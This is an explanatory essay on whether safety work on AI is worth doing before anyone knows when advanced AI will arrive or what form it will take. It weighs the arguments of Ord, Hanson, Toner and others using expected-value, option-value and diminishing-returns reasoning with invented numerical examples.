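# When early safety work loses leverage: uncertain timing and the value of acting now

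## What does it mean for early work to have leverage?

Safety work on a technology is meant to reduce the harm that the technology could do. It includes research, laws, technical standards and the training of specialists, and people can start much of it before the technology exists. Planners of many kinds have faced the question of whether to start when nobody knows when a technology will arrive or exactly what it will be. In artificial intelligence (AI), this question is the subject of an ongoing dispute. Building a house can illustrate most of the terms used in it.

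The *leverage* of a unit of work is how much it changes the outcome, compared with the same unit spent at another time or on something else. Suppose the owner of a half-built house may one day want to charge an electric car in the drive. A workman can lay an empty pipe for the cable in one day while the ground is open, but the same job will take ten days once the drive is paved. A day's work on the pipe now therefore has ten times the leverage of a day's work on it later.

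The owner may never buy the car. We can account for this by calculating the *expected value* of the labour saved, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. If the chance of buying the car is 40 per cent, the pipe saves ten days' labour with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6, so the expected saving is four days. Laying the pipe takes one day, so it is worth doing even though the pipe will probably stay empty.

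*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. If the electrician puts such a pipe into every house he wires, the owner's request for one has no counterfactual impact, however useful the pipe turns out to be. A *trajectory* is the path something follows over time, as opposed to a single outcome. A pipe serves one purpose, but the position of the staircase constrains every later alteration to the house. An early law or standard may similarly change the whole path of a technology and its institutions. This influence matters only if it has *persistence*, meaning that it still has an effect when the technology arrives and afterwards. If a gardener cuts through the pipe in the second year, the effect of installing it does not persist.

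Judging the leverage of early work means comparing it with other uses of the same resources as well as with work done at other times, and people often forget the other uses. A researcher cannot save a day of labour for later as she could save money. Even if a day of her work would be worth more in twenty years, whether she should spend today on something else depends on what else she could do.

### Distance, date and form

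People who call a piece of work premature may have any of three conditions in mind. *Remoteness* is distance in time. Halley's Comet won't pass close to the Sun again until 2061, but astronomers know when it will come and what it will be. *Timing uncertainty* means not knowing the date, and one can express it as a probability distribution over many dates. Nobody knows whether the next great earthquake in San Francisco will strike tonight or in eighty years, but engineers know enough about what it will do to a brick wall to write building codes. *Form uncertainty* means not knowing what the thing will be like, including, for a technology, who will build it or how people will use it. Influenza returns every winter roughly on schedule, but manufacturers have to choose vaccine strains months ahead, and in some years a different strain spreads.

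A distant technology usually has an uncertain date and a vague form as well, so the three conditions are easy to confuse. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts on "high-level machine intelligence", roughly a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. These dates show remoteness, because even odds were decades away, and timing uncertainty, because a further quarter of a century or more separated even odds from near certainty. They give no information about the technology's form, such as how the machine would work or who would own it.

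The spread within one poll also understates how uncertain the date was, because the answers changed from one poll to the next. AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the wording of the question, than a similar group had expected fourteen months earlier.

The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to address it, so early work is more often misdirected. The philosopher Toby Ord called this tendency *nearsightedness* in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. It is only a tendency, since the comet is far off and its form is perfectly clear. An uncertain date doesn't by itself make a threat's form unclear either, as the earthquake shows.

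Another condition is how much notice people get as the date approaches. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word *lumpiness* for the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. If a technology is lumpy, people may get very little notice.

### How the dispute arose around AI

Early doubts were mostly about whether there was anything to prepare for, regardless of timing. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the conclusions of a panel that the president of the main American AI society convened in 2009. Its members were sceptical that machines would one day design ever cleverer machines in an "intelligence explosion", or that humans would lose control on a large scale. As machine learning improved during the 2010s, the argument shifted towards *timelines*, meaning forecasts of when AI will cross some threshold. The threshold of most interest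 here is *transformative AI*, meaning AI able to change civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025), published in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described how that argument used to run. Before ChatGPT, she recalled, it was a bold claim that anything like human-level AI might appear in the first half of this century. She cited a 2016 post whose author spent 8,500 words justifying a probability of more than 10 per cent by 2036. People with "short" timelines thought that very advanced systems might come within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once because safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at the leading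 companies could all take years or decades. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years or so. They called the preparations a waste of time and wanted attention for biased software, surveillance and poor working conditions.

Toner took neither side in the essay and thought both positions perfectly sensible. They conflict less than they seem to, because the short camp was arguing from a chance ("might be built") and the long camp from a most likely date. Someone who gives advanced AI a 10 per cent probability by 2036 can agree that it will probably take more than 30 years. The remaining dispute is whether a chance of that size warrants preparation, which no forecast can settle. Asya Bergal, then at the research group AI Impacts, framed the question as one of probability in a 2020 talk, when she asked whether the chance of human-level AI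 within 20 years was below 5 per cent.

Critics and defenders of safety work have sorted the objections to it in ways that show how easily the conditions are confused with each other. Yampolskiy, a defender, lists an objection called "Too Far", which holds that superintelligent machines (machines far more capable than people) are hundreds or thousands of years away, so any effort on their safety is a waste. He also lists the objection that nobody can do safety work today because there is no superintelligent system to experiment on. That objection is about form, and it would apply equally if the system were due next spring. Yet he treats a further objection, that there is no visible path from current AI to general intelligence, as similar to "Too Far" and gives much the same answer, that safety researchers need all the time they can get. More time partly answers the objection that the machines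 are far off, but it does little for a researcher who does not know which kind of machine to make safe.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) repeats the "Too Far" entry almost word for word and adds two views from the sceptical literature, that there is plenty of time to prepare and that the issue, or parts of it, are too far away to be worth researching. These are different objections. If there is plenty of time, waiting does little harm even if the work would succeed today, whereas someone who thinks the issue is too far away to research expects the work to fail today, even if waiting is dangerous.

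Surveys partly show how common it was to think the work premature. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that an advanced AI system will do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, two thirds thought Russell's version of the AI risk problem was at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found a similar pattern in 2023. Of its respondents, 54 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent called it harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on at the time.

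So researchers do separate the importance of a problem from the value of working on it now. A respondent may have thought the problem was remote, too vague to work on, or no better a use of time than several other good problems, and the question did not distinguish these reasons. The 70 per cent who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority were not necessarily endorsing early work on distant systems, because the examples in that question ranged from long-term existential risk to making present-day algorithms easier to interpret. Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part in the survey.

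The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. In Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* (2025), Toner said that when she entered the field, she counted as having short timelines because she thought very advanced systems were likely enough within a couple of decades to be worth preparing for. She no longer describes herself that way, because "short" has come to mean something like superintelligence before the end of the 2020s. At the end of 2025, Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) noted that several prominent figures had begun to lengthen their forecasts, and that in some circles a decade still counted as long. One reader who replied to Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the shift had happened only in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed aloud at the suggestion that AI might soon take their jobs.

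Readers of the older arguments need to allow for this drift. Someone who called safety work premature because human-level AI was more than 30 years away needs a new reason to hold that view if the estimate falls to ten. Shorter timelines alone don't weaken the objection that nobody knew what the systems would be like, though that objection may be weaker if we have since learned more about them.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

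Sceptics hold that safety work on a technology is worth little while nobody knows when it will arrive or what form it will take. They would work on current problems first and return to the technology once its form is clearer. Defenders of early work hold that this uncertainty reduces people's influence over the outcome but does not remove it, and that some kinds of work are most valuable when done early.

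The sceptical position contains a weak claim, that early work is worth less than the same work done later, and a strong claim, that early work is worth almost nothing.

Ord, who wants more effort on such risks, accepts the weak claim for much of the work. He imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the most pressing risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway (the point about counterfactual impact), or that policy mattered more. Later researchers may also have tools that make the whole job easier. For such reasons, Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He offered no calculation, but the figure does not need extreme assumptions, since four independent discounts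 of one half each leave a sixteenth.

His estimate applies to *targeted work*, which helps only if the technology takes a particular form. He guessed that other labour might be worth ten times as much early on if it builds *general-purpose resources*, such as money, skills, supporters and political influence, which people can apply to whatever problem appears, or if it goes into *course setting*, which means working out the direction an effort should take and moving it there. He was less sure about *serial depth*, the number of steps that researchers must take one after another, however many people are working. These are all one philosopher's judgements of plausibility, not based on measurements.

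Even if the tenth is right, it supports only the weak claim, because it compares research at two dates and doesn't show whether early research is better than the next-best use of a researcher's time. Suppose research at the best moment is worth fifty times that alternative. At a tenth of that value, the same research done too early is still worth five times the alternative. But if research at the best moment is worth only twice the alternative, doing it early is worth a fifth of the alternative and is a mistake.

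The strong claim therefore needs much more evidence. Its defenders have to show that early work loses nearly all its value. Ten halvings would reduce the value to about a thousandth, but four would not be enough. They also have to show that this holds for every kind of early work, since a single kind that keeps its value would refute the claim. A list of early projects that went astray is good evidence for the weak claim, but it does not establish the strong one.

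Yampolskiy replies to the "Too Far" objection that it ignores a "non-zero possibility" of superintelligence arriving early. This answers a sceptic who says early safety work has no value, but not one who says it has almost none. A probability can be above zero and still too small to matter, so a defender of early work has to say roughly how large it is. Showing that early work has some value also doesn't settle how many people or how much money it deserves, because that value might still be steeply discounted and close to zero.

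## Why might it be too early to act?

Suppose a rich woman in London in 1700 wants a future colony on the Moon to go well. She is confident that people will settle there one day, and she has good reason to care how they start, since a colony's first laws and customs can last for centuries. But she doesn't know when the settlers will leave, who will send them, how they will travel or what kind of government they will live under. She might pay lawyers to draft a treaty dividing the Moon between the kings of Europe, or pay a naval surgeon to find a way to keep meat fresh on a very long voyage.

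Neither project would help a colonist much today. Most of Europe's monarchies have gone, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon, and the Apollo astronauts got there in about three days. A colonist will need shelter from cosmic rays, which physicists did not discover until 1912. More than three centuries later, there is still no colony, so we can't say with confidence what she should have done instead.

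One piece of work from her own time did turn out to matter. Isaac Newton had published his laws of motion and gravitation in 1687, and engineers later used them to plan the Apollo flights. But Newton wanted to explain the motions of planets and comets, and did not need a lunar planner to prompt him.

Hanson made a similar point using problems that did eventually arrive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), his interviewers raised the idea of "field building", which means training and supporting researchers now so that a community of experts exists when it is needed. Hanson asked them to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He thought it would be silly to set up a field of nuclear-conflict studies at that date. People should start building a field roughly as far ahead as it takes to build,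 so if that takes 20 years, they should start about 20 years before the field is needed, not 200.

In a fairly common comparison from online arguments about AI safety, tenth-century Chinese philosophers try to make the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, safe using what they know about fire arrows. Fire arrows are a primitive relative of the rocket, but they mislead the philosophers, who could learn a good deal from them about burns and stray sparks without learning anything about guidance computers. Defenders of early AI safety research reply that it is more like Chinese mathematicians working on calculus and gravity, which is difficult but much easier than engineering a particular rocket centuries in advance. Newton's case partly supports them, because the mathematics did prove essential, but it also shows that people may do such work for reasons unrelated to rockets.

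The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, took a more moderate view. They wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial society and prepared for it, but that trying to foresee electricity or computers would have been futile. A magistrate in the 1770s could visit a cotton mill and worry about the children working there, but public electricity supply was still a century away. Narayanan and Kapoor use the comparison to explain why they describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's but decline to look beyond it. They expect to see the next stage more clearly once that world has arrived.

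This advice depends on their view that AI will not make a sudden leap. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepted that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denied that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. If the reply is right, people may not see the next stage clearly before they are in it.

### The steps of the argument

The case for waiting has four premises:

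1. Work done now will probably miss the real problem, because nobody can yet see what the problem will be.
2. If the work does address the real problem, other people would probably have done it anyway before anyone needed it.
3. If nobody else would have done it, people with later tools could do it more cheaply.
4. Money saved now will grow, so it will pay for more work later.

If all four are true, people should wait unless they have some special reason to start early.

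Ord's point about nearsightedness supports the claim that early work will miss its target. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, he wrote that we can't fault an early researcher for lacking omniscience, but we can fault her for putting herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck". She could have waited until she knew what mattered most. This criticism is fair only if the threat would still be ahead after she had waited.

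Hanson (2022) argued more practically in *Why not wait on AI risk?* that controlling a system has usually depended mainly on knowing in detail how it does its job. He therefore saw little point in planning how to control AI systems long before anyone can see how they do the tasks where losing control would matter. In the 2019 interview, he had likewise said that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions.

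In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, judged his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but said that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the point. Narayanan and Kapoor added that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, which in their view had not happened by 2025, while the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users surprised almost everyone. This is one forecaster's record over about five years, so it is weak evidence about forecasts over thirty. But it suggests that premature work on laws and social effects is more likely to address the wrong problems than premature work on the technology itself.

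The claim that others would do the work anyway depends on who suffers when AI goes wrong. Hanson gives the example of a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to the right places. The firm would soon notice and replace it. Companies therefore have their own reasons to keep their systems under control, and outsiders don't need to start on the problem decades ahead. Hanson accepts that a firm's failure can hurt other people, as a car crash does, but he thinks liability insurance deals with this. Insurance works only if somebody can pay for the damage. An insurer can cover a wrecked car and perhaps a wrecked factory, but none could pay for the loss of a country, and a company has less reason to prevent harm that nobody could make it pay for.

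Suppose companies will solve a problem by 2035 and nobody needs the solution before 2040. A researcher who solves it in 2015 brings the answer forward by twenty years without affecting the outcome. Someone who waits until 2035 can see what the companies have left undone and work on that.

Later tools often make work cheaper. The first human genome sequence took more than a decade and cost roughly three billion dollars, and a laboratory can now produce one for under a thousand dollars. But the price fell partly because people had spent that money on sequencing, so someone who waits for better tools is relying on others to keep working in the meantime.

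The claim about savings is the most straightforward. Ord estimated that money in a bank or the stock market earns a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. That is too generous if researchers' pay also rises. Money that grows by 4 per cent a year is worth about 2.7 times as much after 25 years, but if pay grows by 2 per cent a year, it buys only about 1.6 times as much work. The argument also doesn't apply directly to time, because a young researcher who waits can earn money or learn new skills but can't save the year itself for later.

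### How large the discount could be

Ord's figure of less than a tenth combines several separate discounts, and an example shows how they multiply.

Suppose that a foundation can pay for a research project in either 2015 or 2040. The project has a 30 per cent chance of addressing the right problem if it is funded in 2015 and a 90 per cent chance if it is funded in 2040, which makes early work worth a third as much. The chance that nobody else would do the work rises from 50 to 75 per cent, because by 2040 the foundation can see what others have neglected. This multiplies the relative value of early work by two thirds. Better tools will also halve the labour needed, which multiplies it by a half. Together, these three factors make early work worth a ninth as much as later work. If the foundation's money also buys twice as much labour after 25 years, early work is worth only an eighteenth as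 much.

On these invented numbers Ord's guess looks reasonable, but the result depends heavily on what other people will do. Suppose that by 2040 the problem is famous and thousands of researchers are working on it, so there is only a 10 per cent chance that the foundation's project would otherwise go undone. Early work is then five times as likely as later work to make a difference, whereas before it was less likely. If the other numbers stay the same, early work is worth five sixths as much as later work, or five twelfths once we count the growth of the money. The premise that others will do the work anyway, which looked like a reason to wait, now almost cancels the other discounts, apart from the growth of the money.

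Which version is right depends on whether other people arrive in time and work on the right things. Ord wrote that others might do the work anyway, and he had mainstream AI researchers in mind. If they would finish it before anyone needed it, the early researcher gains nothing by going first, but she may gain a great deal if they arrive in large numbers but too late.

### Hanson's burden of proof

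Hanson told AI Impacts that AI would be a big fraction of the world when it arrived and would certainly deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but he objected to the timing. He said that people should wait for most things to "show themselves in a substantial form" before trying to imagine the problems and deal with them. Anyone who wants to start sooner has to show that the case is an exception, for example because people will face an important choice early on.

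Hanson accepted one such exception in principle. If AI appeared all at once, in one place, and nobody could influence it afterwards, people would have to do the work beforehand, and they would have to do it now because they couldn't predict the date. He thought others overestimated the probability of this scenario, because innovation is rarely that lumpy. By 2019 many people who worried about AI had moved away from the scenario, and Hanson said he had heard few other reasons for starting early. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he again asked why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable if AI isn't unusually lumpy, and said he was puzzled by experts who reject the sudden scenario but still treat AI risk as a priority.

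One possible answer comes from Hanson's own remark that people should start building a field as far ahead as the building takes. By that reasoning, if a safeguard takes 30 years to prepare, work on it should start 30 years before it is needed, even if the technology advances smoothly. Hanson could accept this and say that AI is still much more than 30 years away, but the dispute would then be about the date rather than how lumpy progress is.

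His other reasons concern what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. He thought AI risk occupied far too many of the people who think seriously about the future. He wanted them to spread their attention across many scenarios, roughly in proportion to how likely each is, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. He did not object to groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios. This reasoning allows some early work on AI but rules out making it the default subject.

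Hanson also worried that early warnings could do harm. If many people publicly raise the alarm before AI is an acute problem, the public may learn to dismiss such warnings as scaremongering and keep dismissing them once the problem is acute. Some early work would then do more harm than good. This is a serious worry for public campaigns, but mathematical research on how to specify a machine's goals, done without publicity, is unlikely to make people dismiss later warnings.

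### Does the comparison fit AI?

Moving the planner from 1700 to 1960 shows which features of the lunar example matter. She still doesn't know who will build the colony or when, and neither do we. But a Soviet probe has already hit the Moon, and she can study real rockets. Governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty seven years later, before anyone had walked on the Moon, and its ban on national claims is still in force. We can't yet tell whether the treaty will make a colony go well, but it is clearly relevant to one, and we can't say that of the lawyers' work in 1700.

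Early work isn't hopeless just because the date and the builders are unknown. The trouble in 1700 was that the colony was centuries away and no existing machine resembled the one that would make the journey.

The argument for saving money now and spending it later is much stronger when the danger is centuries away. If invested money doubles every 30 years, waiting 30 years doubles the planner's budget, but waiting 300 years multiplies it by about a thousand. A wait that long also leaves time for other people to do the work and for better tools to appear. If the planner acts now, her work is very likely to miss its target because there is no working precursor.

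Most experts polled by 2014 did not think AI was centuries away. Ord took their answers to mean that roughly human-level AI, and most of the risk from it, was some 25 to 35 years away. Over 30 years, growth in savings might halve the relative value of early work, but it could not make that value negligible. Hanson, however, had used AI researchers' own estimates of past progress to argue in 2012 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

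People in those years also had some idea of what AI would be like. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of a discussion about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small AI safety non-profit. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, thought the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, supposed that somebody, probably Google, might build a vision system as good as the human visual cortex within 10 or 20 years. He asked whether a safe AI could include such a system, since nobody can fully understand what it does internally.

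These guesses were much better than anything a lunar planner could have managed in the year 1000. Machine learning did become the main method, and large technology companies did build the leading systems. But the participants did not know what those systems would look like. They talked about vision modules, theorem provers and programs that rewrite themselves, whereas the leading systems of 2026 grew out of language models. They also disagreed about what their guesses meant for safety work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had little hope of handing safety results to some unknown project 30 years later, and thought that its builders would have to design for safety from the ground up. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt was less convinced of this, and suggested that the more technical safety work people did, the later in the process a builder could add safety.

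By the time of his September 2019 interview, Hanson's comparison with the year 1000 exaggerated even his own forecast. Nuclear weapons were more than nine centuries away in 1000, while his lower estimate for human-level AI was one century. He knew that researchers typically answered 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted their answers because they were inconsistent. In one survey, their dates for when most people would lose their jobs to machines were about twice as far off as their dates for when computers could do almost everything. This inconsistency is a good reason to doubt the 50-year figure but not to replace it with a larger one, because a careless estimate can be too high or too low.

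Hanson's view of the precursors was stronger. The most impressive system people mentioned to him was AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go. He admitted that it was a jump in progress, but no bigger than other jumps in the previous 70 years of computing. He said an experienced AI researcher could list all the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real tasks. Impressive demonstrations had also excited people in earlier decades, including the 1960s and the 1990s. Seven months before the interview, OpenAI had announced a closer precursor, GPT-2, which was a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. But it was one of many lines of research, and few people could have picked it out with any confidence, which limited its use to planners.

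Hanson restated his case in June 2022 and still thought AI had a long way to go. He noted that it made up less than 5 per cent of the economy, and said that people had only vague ideas of what AI systems would look like if they contributed much more. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) observed that such models had "spooked a great many", some of whom now wanted governments to slow or stop AI progress until researchers had learned to control it. He was not persuaded, and still thought it unlikely that the owners of powerful and profitable AI systems, who would test and monitor them heavily, would fail to notice a radical change in the systems' behaviour.

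In 2026 neither feature of the lunar example fits AI easily. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* described how quickly the programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. In October 2025 he dismissed them and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time at certain software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast covered only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and it put the limit far lower, at hours or days, for work that the systems could complete nine times out of ten.

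Programmers use today's AI systems for their daily work, and researchers can examine them. For anyone concerned with systems like these, AI has therefore appeared "in a substantial form", and Hanson's own rule now favours doing safety work. His warning about demonstrations is still fair, though, and 80,000 Hours itself raised the possibility that 2026 was just another cycle of excitement. Nearsightedness can even be a reason to focus on the near future. A commenter on Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argued that safety work is easier to design for a world in which advanced AI arrives soon, because less will have changed by then.

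One commenter on the essay *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* argued that language models lack abilities a general intelligence would need, such as working out which skills they are missing and learning them efficiently. On this view, progress in language models isn't progress towards general intelligence, so it gives little reason to expect general intelligence soon. Richard Chappell replied in January 2026 that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen startling progress, and in which a fair number of experts take the prospect seriously, than before any such signs appear or centuries after them.

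Chappell's reply is about when superintelligence will arrive, so it could be right even if the sceptic is right about language models. In that case, superintelligence might be fairly close but take a form nobody has seen. Most of the savings and many of the better tools would then arrive too late to help, but safety work on today's models could still miss the real problem.

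## How do distance, uncertain dates and unknown form each change the value of acting now?

Suppose that a team of engineers can spend a year designing a safety test for a machine that nobody has built yet. The test will prevent harm only if the team finishes before the machine arrives and the test suits the machine that does arrive. The year is also wasted if another team would have designed an equally good test in time, or if everyone has forgotten the test by the time they need it. The expected value of the work is therefore

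value = P(ready in time) × P(fits the form the technology takes) × P(not done anyway) × P(effect lasts) × size of benefit

where P stands for probability. Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. P(not done anyway), for example, is the chance that nobody else would have produced the test, given that it is ready and fits. A test that fits well may be a fairly obvious one, so this chance can be lower than it would be for a test picked at random.

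To decide when to do the work, the team compares the value of doing a year's work now with the value of doing it later. The size of the benefit is usually the same in both cases, so only the probabilities matter. Because this compares equal amounts of work rather than equal amounts of money, a funder whose savings will buy twice as much work later has to double the later figure.

Uncertainty about a future machine's form makes a test written now less likely to fit it, and waiting improves the chance of a fit only if the form becomes clearer in the meantime. Uncertainty about when the machine will arrive makes a team less likely to be ready, especially if the team starts late. Distance gives the team more time to prepare, but it indirectly weakens the case for early work because a distant machine is usually harder to picture, other people have decades to do the work, and a test written now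 has longer to fall out of use.

### A machine that will arrive in exactly a century

Suppose everyone knows that the machine will arrive in 100 years. The team can work on its test now or leave the job to successors in 70 years. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Work done now | Work done in 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in time | 100% | 80% |
| Fits the form | 5% | 50% |
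| Not done anyway | 40% | 40% |
| Effect lasts until arrival | 50% | 90% |
| All four together | 1% | 14.4% |

Waiting makes the work about 14 times as valuable, mostly because the later team is ten times as likely to design a test that fits. The later team could still finish late, since 30 years is not always enough. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) cite a median of 7.3 years between a new drug's first human trial and permission to sell it, and note that space missions frequently take more than two decades to yield results. But when people know the date, they can count back from it and start early enough to allow for delays.

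Early work does better if the machine's form is already clear. If a test designed now is also 50 per cent likely to fit, the early work has a 10 per cent chance of success against 14.4 per cent for the later work, so waiting is only slightly better. If the test is also something people tend to keep, such as a mathematical proof, and has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, the early work's chance rises to 18 per cent and acting now is better. The machine is still a century away in both cases, so its distance favoured waiting only because an early test was likely to be wrong or forgotten.

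### The same chance every year

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson considered a technology that might appear all at once in any year. If the average wait is 200 years, the chance that it appears next year is 1 in 200. He thought that was high enough that people had better do something.

The chance that such a technology has still not arrived after 30 years is 0.995 to the power of 30, or 0.86, so a team that waits 30 years has a fairly small chance, 14 per cent, of starting too late. If a test designed now is 20 per cent likely to fit, waiting is better if a test designed 30 years later would be more than about 23 per cent likely to fit. If the yearly chance of arrival were 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, making the average wait 20 years, the team would have a 79 per cent chance of starting too late, and the later test would have to be nearly five times as likely to fit to make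 up for it.

Waiting can improve the fit if the technology's form becomes clear gradually over the next few decades, because the team can learn a lot in that time. If the form becomes clear only just before the technology arrives, the team will know no more in 30 years than it does now, and the 14 per cent is a pure loss.

The team won't learn anything about the date by waiting either. *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, a paper by Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda on when firms should invest, points out that if an event has a constant chance of happening, "wait and see" gives a firm no new information about when to expect it. After 30 uneventful years, the average remaining wait is still two centuries. The team then faces the same choice it faced at the start, so any reason that justified waiting the first time justifies it again, and a consistent team will either start now or never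 start.

Hanson said that assuming a constant yearly chance of AI arriving overstates the chance that it arrives early, because progress comes mostly in small steps. A technology expected to take two centuries would then arrive perhaps 10 per cent earlier or later than that, but not next year.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the technology needs 100 separate advances, one after another, and each has a constant chance of happening at any time and takes two years on average. The average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) is only 20 years, because the fast and slow steps largely cancel out. For a single step with the same average, it would be 200 years. With 100 steps, waiting 30 years would carry practically no risk of being too late.

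The calculation assumes that people know how many steps remain. If the number might be 10 or 500, the date is again very uncertain, even though every step is small. Hanson accepted that someone with no idea how close we are would face something like a random date. He was confident because he thought experienced AI researchers could roughly tell how far there was to go, and they were not saying "almost there". So his argument depends on their judgement of the distance as well as on smooth progress.

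Someone who is saving money has a better reason to wait than someone who is saving nothing. At the earlier growth rates, 4 per cent a year for investments and 2 for pay, savings buy about 1.8 times as much work after 30 years. Multiplying by 0.86 for the risk of being too late reduces that to about 1.5 times. But the money may be gone by then. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put the wealth available to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, at about $32 billion in October 2022. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

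### When waiting buys information

Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open *option value*. In an example from the economist Zhao, a project costs $84 and will pay either $5 or $15 a year for ever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, those payments are worth $50 or $150 today. The average is $100, so investing now gains $16 on average.

Next year, however, everyone will know which amount the project pays. An investor who waits can refuse the project if it pays $5 and accept it if it pays $15, which would gain her $66. She has a 50% chance of that gain, and it comes a year late, so waiting is worth $30 today. She should wait, even though investing now would also make money on average.

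Zhao lists four conditions for waiting to have this value: the payoff is uncertain, the investor can delay, she can learn more by delaying, and the investment is hard to reverse. In the example, if she learns nothing during the year, she still gains $16 on average, but a year later, so waiting is worth only about $14.50 and she should invest now. If she will learn the payment but somebody else may take the project first, waiting is better only when the chance of losing the project is below about 47 per cent.

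The engineers designing a safety test may learn too little by waiting, or the machine may arrive while they wait. Starting now and waiting are both hard to reverse, because the engineers can't recover a wasted year or go back and prepare once the machine has arrived. They can limit the time they might waste by working for a year and then deciding whether to continue, instead of committing to ten years.

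Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modelled firms that expect a single change in tax policy but don't know what it will be. They stop investing for a while, then take up the delayed projects once the uncertainty is over, which produces a temporary boom. Waiting makes sense because the projects are still available after the new tax is known. A safety team can also wait to learn what form the technology will take, but this makes sense only if it finds out early enough to finish its project. If people learn the form from the first dangerous machine, there may be no later boom in safety work to make up for the delay.

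Sometimes people can only learn about a risk by working on it. In his 2014 essay on nearsightedness, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord allowed that some specialist research might have to come early to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. A team that waits for others to find this out may wait a long time, particularly if they are all waiting too. Option value then favours a small early project, because its results will help people decide whether to pay for a larger one.

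### Fewer people work on an early arrival

If the technology arrives early, everyone else also has less time to work on the problem. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that an extra year of work is therefore more valuable if the technology comes early than if it comes late. The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra year of work achieves less as the total grows.

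In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt imagined that a problem is solved only once people have put in a certain amount of work. For a problem such as how to write down human values precisely, we may not know that amount even to the nearest factor of ten, so he proposed treating every doubling of the work as equally likely to bring the solution. He therefore expected returns to diminish, because each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

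If the difficulty lies somewhere between x and y person-years, the chance of having solved the problem after z person-years is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that one more person-year solves it is approximately

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

which falls in proportion to the total work already done. Suppose the difficulty could be anything from 10 to a million person-years. Each tenfold increase in the work then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. One person-year added to 1,000 has about a 1 in 11,500 chance of making the difference, and one added to 50,000 has about a 1 in 576,000 chance, which is fifty times smaller.

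Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the technology arrives early, after people have done 1,000 person-years of safety work, and a 95 per cent chance that it arrives late, after 50,000. We can calculate how much each possibility adds to the value of an extra person-year by dividing its probability by its total work. The early arrival adds 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, and the late one adds 0.95/50,000, or 0.000019. The early arrival therefore accounts for about 72 per cent of the value, even though it has only a 5 per cent chance of happening.

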